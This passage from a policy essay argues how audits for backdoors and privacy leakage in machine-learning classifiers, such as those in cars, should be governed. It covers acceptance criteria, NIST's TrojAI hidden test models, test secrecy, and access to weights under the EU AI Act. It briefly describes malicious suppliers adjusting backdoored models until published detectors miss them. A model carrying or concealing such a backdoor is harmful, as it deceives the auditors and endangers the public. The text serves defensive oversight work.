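A regulator should set the acceptance criterion, because it depends on how much harm the public should tolerate. Researchers can calculate that an attack identifies 3% of the canaries, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide whether 3% is too many. A standards committee that includes carmakers shouldn't decide that either.

A regulator would still need help from the people who devised the test. Suppose a vehicle regulator decides that at most one approved classifier in 100,000 may contain a backdoor, and assumes that one in 1,000 submitted classifiers has one. The test must then catch 99% of the backdoored classifiers. To show this with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to detect every one of 299 planted backdoors, five times as many as in the earlier example. Today's detectors would almost certainly miss some, so the regulator would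 have to accept a higher risk or demand other evidence, such as control over the suppliers.

A data protection authority has the clearest mandate to write the privacy guidelines, but its pass mark could conflict with the vehicle regulator's. If the classifier has to memorise some rare signs to recognise them, a strict limit on leakage could make the car less safe. The two authorities should therefore set their pass marks together, or at least base them on tests of the same models.

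A certifier could use provisional figures in the meantime. For example, it could require every auditor to report the same quantities for two years without failing anyone, then set a limit once it knows what carefully built models achieve. That limit might merely match current industry practice, so the certifier should announce in advance what harm it wants to prevent.

### Keeping the hidden models

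An auditor who builds her own control models also decides how hard her test will be. An outside body could instead grade her detectors on models she has never seen, much as outside assessors send unlabelled samples to blood-testing laboratories.

NIST has shown that this is practical. Of TrojAI's 19,264 models, the teams had 8,770 to learn from, and NIST used the other 10,494 for grading. Because the teams' software was untrusted code running on a government computer, each program ran in its own virtual machine, isolated from the others.

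Teams could use a small practice set to check whether their software would start. For official results, the software also had to accept new collections of models and retrain itself on them. This would be very useful in an audit, because an auditor could retrain the same detector on controls that match the carmaker's classifier.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have "a dedicated 'AI Red Team' or a certification body" test models before using them in critical systems. Only the certification body would have to defend a clean result to outsiders, and to do that it would need error rates measured on hidden models.

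The recommendation leaves open who should found and pay for such a body, and what a model would have to do to pass. It is a judgement by people who spent years running these tests, not a result of TrojAI's experiments. Still, they know better than almost anyone how easily a detector can look good on familiar models. They also recommend checking where data and models come from and monitoring the model in use, so they aren't claiming a certificate would be enough.

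National cyber agencies could also keep hidden models, since they have secure buildings and staff used to handling secrets. But some of them belong to intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, which also breaks into other people's systems. A foreign carmaker might reasonably ask whether such an agency would report every useful backdoor it found. TrojAI was also funded by an intelligence research agency, although TrojAI's openness makes that less of a concern.

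Two or three organizations in different countries, each keeping its own test models, would be more credible than one. Each could grade the same detectors, and a large difference between a detector's scores would show that its performance depends on how the test was built. This would cost more, particularly for large language models, which account for only 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 models.

### Should the tests be secret?

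Fernández Llorca and colleagues want audit tests kept secret so that developers can't tune a model to them. This tuning especially worries them because the available software libraries contain a limited number of attacks, so a developer could train a model to resist all of them and still leave it vulnerable to others. They describe a similar risk in driving tests, where a manufacturer could tune a car to brake for the standard dummy but not for pedestrians who are dressed differently.

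The argument for secrecy is even stronger for backdoors, because the person who benefits from knowing the test may be a malicious supplier rather than a careless carmaker. Such a supplier can run the published detectors on a backdoored model and adjust it until none of them raises an alarm. In the few experiments that included attackers of this kind, they did well at evading detection.

The best argument for publishing the tests is that errors in secret ones can go unnoticed for years. Pintor and colleagues found the fault in four popular evasion libraries because the code was public. If those libraries had been confidential audit tools, auditors might still be discarding successful attacks and passing vulnerable models. When tests are secret, a carmaker that fails also has no fair way to contest the result, and customers can't tell a strict auditor from a lax one.

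Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Auditors change jobs, and a company that submits many models learns a little about the test from each verdict. Security engineers have long preferred systems that stay secure even when an attacker knows how they work, and Carlini and colleagues applied the same principle to defences against evasion attacks.

Auditors can resolve much of the dispute by publishing the method and keeping the test cases secret. TrojAI worked roughly this way, publishing example models and testing software but hiding the models used for grading. In a privacy test, the auditor needs to keep only the coin tosses and the held-out canaries secret, and only until she has finished with the model. She can then publish everything except the customers' data.

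Under this compromise, a malicious supplier would still know which published detectors to evade, so an auditor could add one that she doesn't name. To guard against a useless or unfair secret detector, the keeper of the hidden models could grade it and publish its error rates without describing how it works. The carmaker should be able to challenge a failure by having a second auditor examine the evidence in confidence. Auditors would also have to replace their secret detectors now and then and publish the old ones, so that other researchers could learn from the detectors' errors.

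### Who may demand the weights and the training data?

The 2024 study proposed giving a trusted third party confidential access. The black-box proof by Goldwasser and colleagues is a strong reason to include the weights in a backdoor audit. A privacy audit needs a list of the training records.

Companies have serious reasons to refuse. The weights may be the most valuable thing a developer owns, and anyone who stole them from an auditor could prepare white-box attacks on every car that uses the model. Handing over the footage would also expose the customers whose privacy the audit is supposed to protect. A developer can perhaps manage these risks with one auditor, but if it sells in thirty countries, an authority in each could hold its own copy of the weights and footage.

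European law already gives some bodies a right of access. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, market surveillance authorities can get full access to the data used to train and test a high-risk system. A notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, can get the training data too. It can also demand the trained model and its parameters, but only if this is necessary and all other reasonable ways of checking have been tried and proved insufficient. Data protection authorities can demand the personal data and other information they need for an investigation.

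Making access to the weights a last resort, though understandable, doesn't suit a search for backdoors. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, so the certifier would have no obvious sign that the other checks were insufficient. A guideline could state that queries alone can't justify a finding that a model has no backdoors, which would give the certifier grounds to ask for the weights from the start.

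These rights also cover fewer models than they seem to. For most Annex III uses, the Act lets providers assess themselves without a notified body. The high-risk duties don't apply directly to cars, so the carmaker's auditor would need a right under vehicle law or a clause in her contract.

A right to inspect a finished model also comes too late for the best privacy test, in which the auditor decides by coin toss, before training starts, which records to include. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue more generally that researchers should focus more on the training process, and suggest that developers could collect evidence for their claims as they train. An access rule could require a developer to hold back a random part of its data, record the split and keep that record sealed until an auditor asks for it. The carmaker would give up a small share of its training footage, and nobody outside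 the company would have to see any footage before the audit.

The auditor could test the model without receiving a copy of it or the footage. The carmaker could put both on an isolated computer run by a neutral third party, and the auditor could send in her software, as the TrojAI teams did. Only the results would leave the computer. British secure research environments already check models trained on health records in a similar way. This would keep the carmaker's data private from the auditor and her tests secret from the carmaker. She would still have to confirm that the model on the computer is the one in the cars, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the files.

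### One way to divide the work

The arguments above favour the following division. It is a proposal, and no institution has adopted it.

| Job | Who should lead | Main reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devise the method | Researchers, with public money for repeated tests | They know how attacks fail | They lose interest once the method is no longer new |
| Turn it into a standard | CEN-CENELEC in Europe and ISO/IEC elsewhere, starting from a draft that OWASP or NIST has tried out | Certifiers can refer to it | The text is out of date when it appears |
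| Set the acceptance criterion | The sector regulator, together with the data protection authority | They answer to the public for the harm | They lack the expertise to set a meaningful figure |
| Keep the hidden models | NIST and at least one similar body in another country | NIST has already done it | Governments stop paying, or carmakers don't trust them |

The standard could be short, which would reduce the risk in the second row. It could require a minimum number of control models, the sanity checks and a third verdict of "inconclusive", and refer to a separate list of current detectors and attacks. The committee would then rarely have to change the standard, while researchers would update the list every few months. Lawyers may dislike a legal standard that depends on a list somebody else can change, so the committee might have to approve each new version of the list.

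The most serious objection is that dividing responsibility among four institutions leaves none of them accountable. If a backdoored classifier ended up in vehicles on the road, the researchers could blame the standard, the committee could blame the regulator's pass mark, and the regulator could blame the hidden models. A single agency with its own testers, like the bodies that investigate air accidents, could act faster and would be solely responsible for failures.

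Giving the whole job to a single agency would be reasonable for a country that already has a suitable one and is willing to hire the experts. But an agency that invents the test, sets the pass mark and grades its own detectors has little reason to discover that the test doesn't work. Evasion researchers made the mistake of evaluating their own work for years, when they attacked only their own defences. A government that prefers a single agency should at least pay outsiders to build some of the hidden models and publish how many of the backdoors in those models the agency missed.
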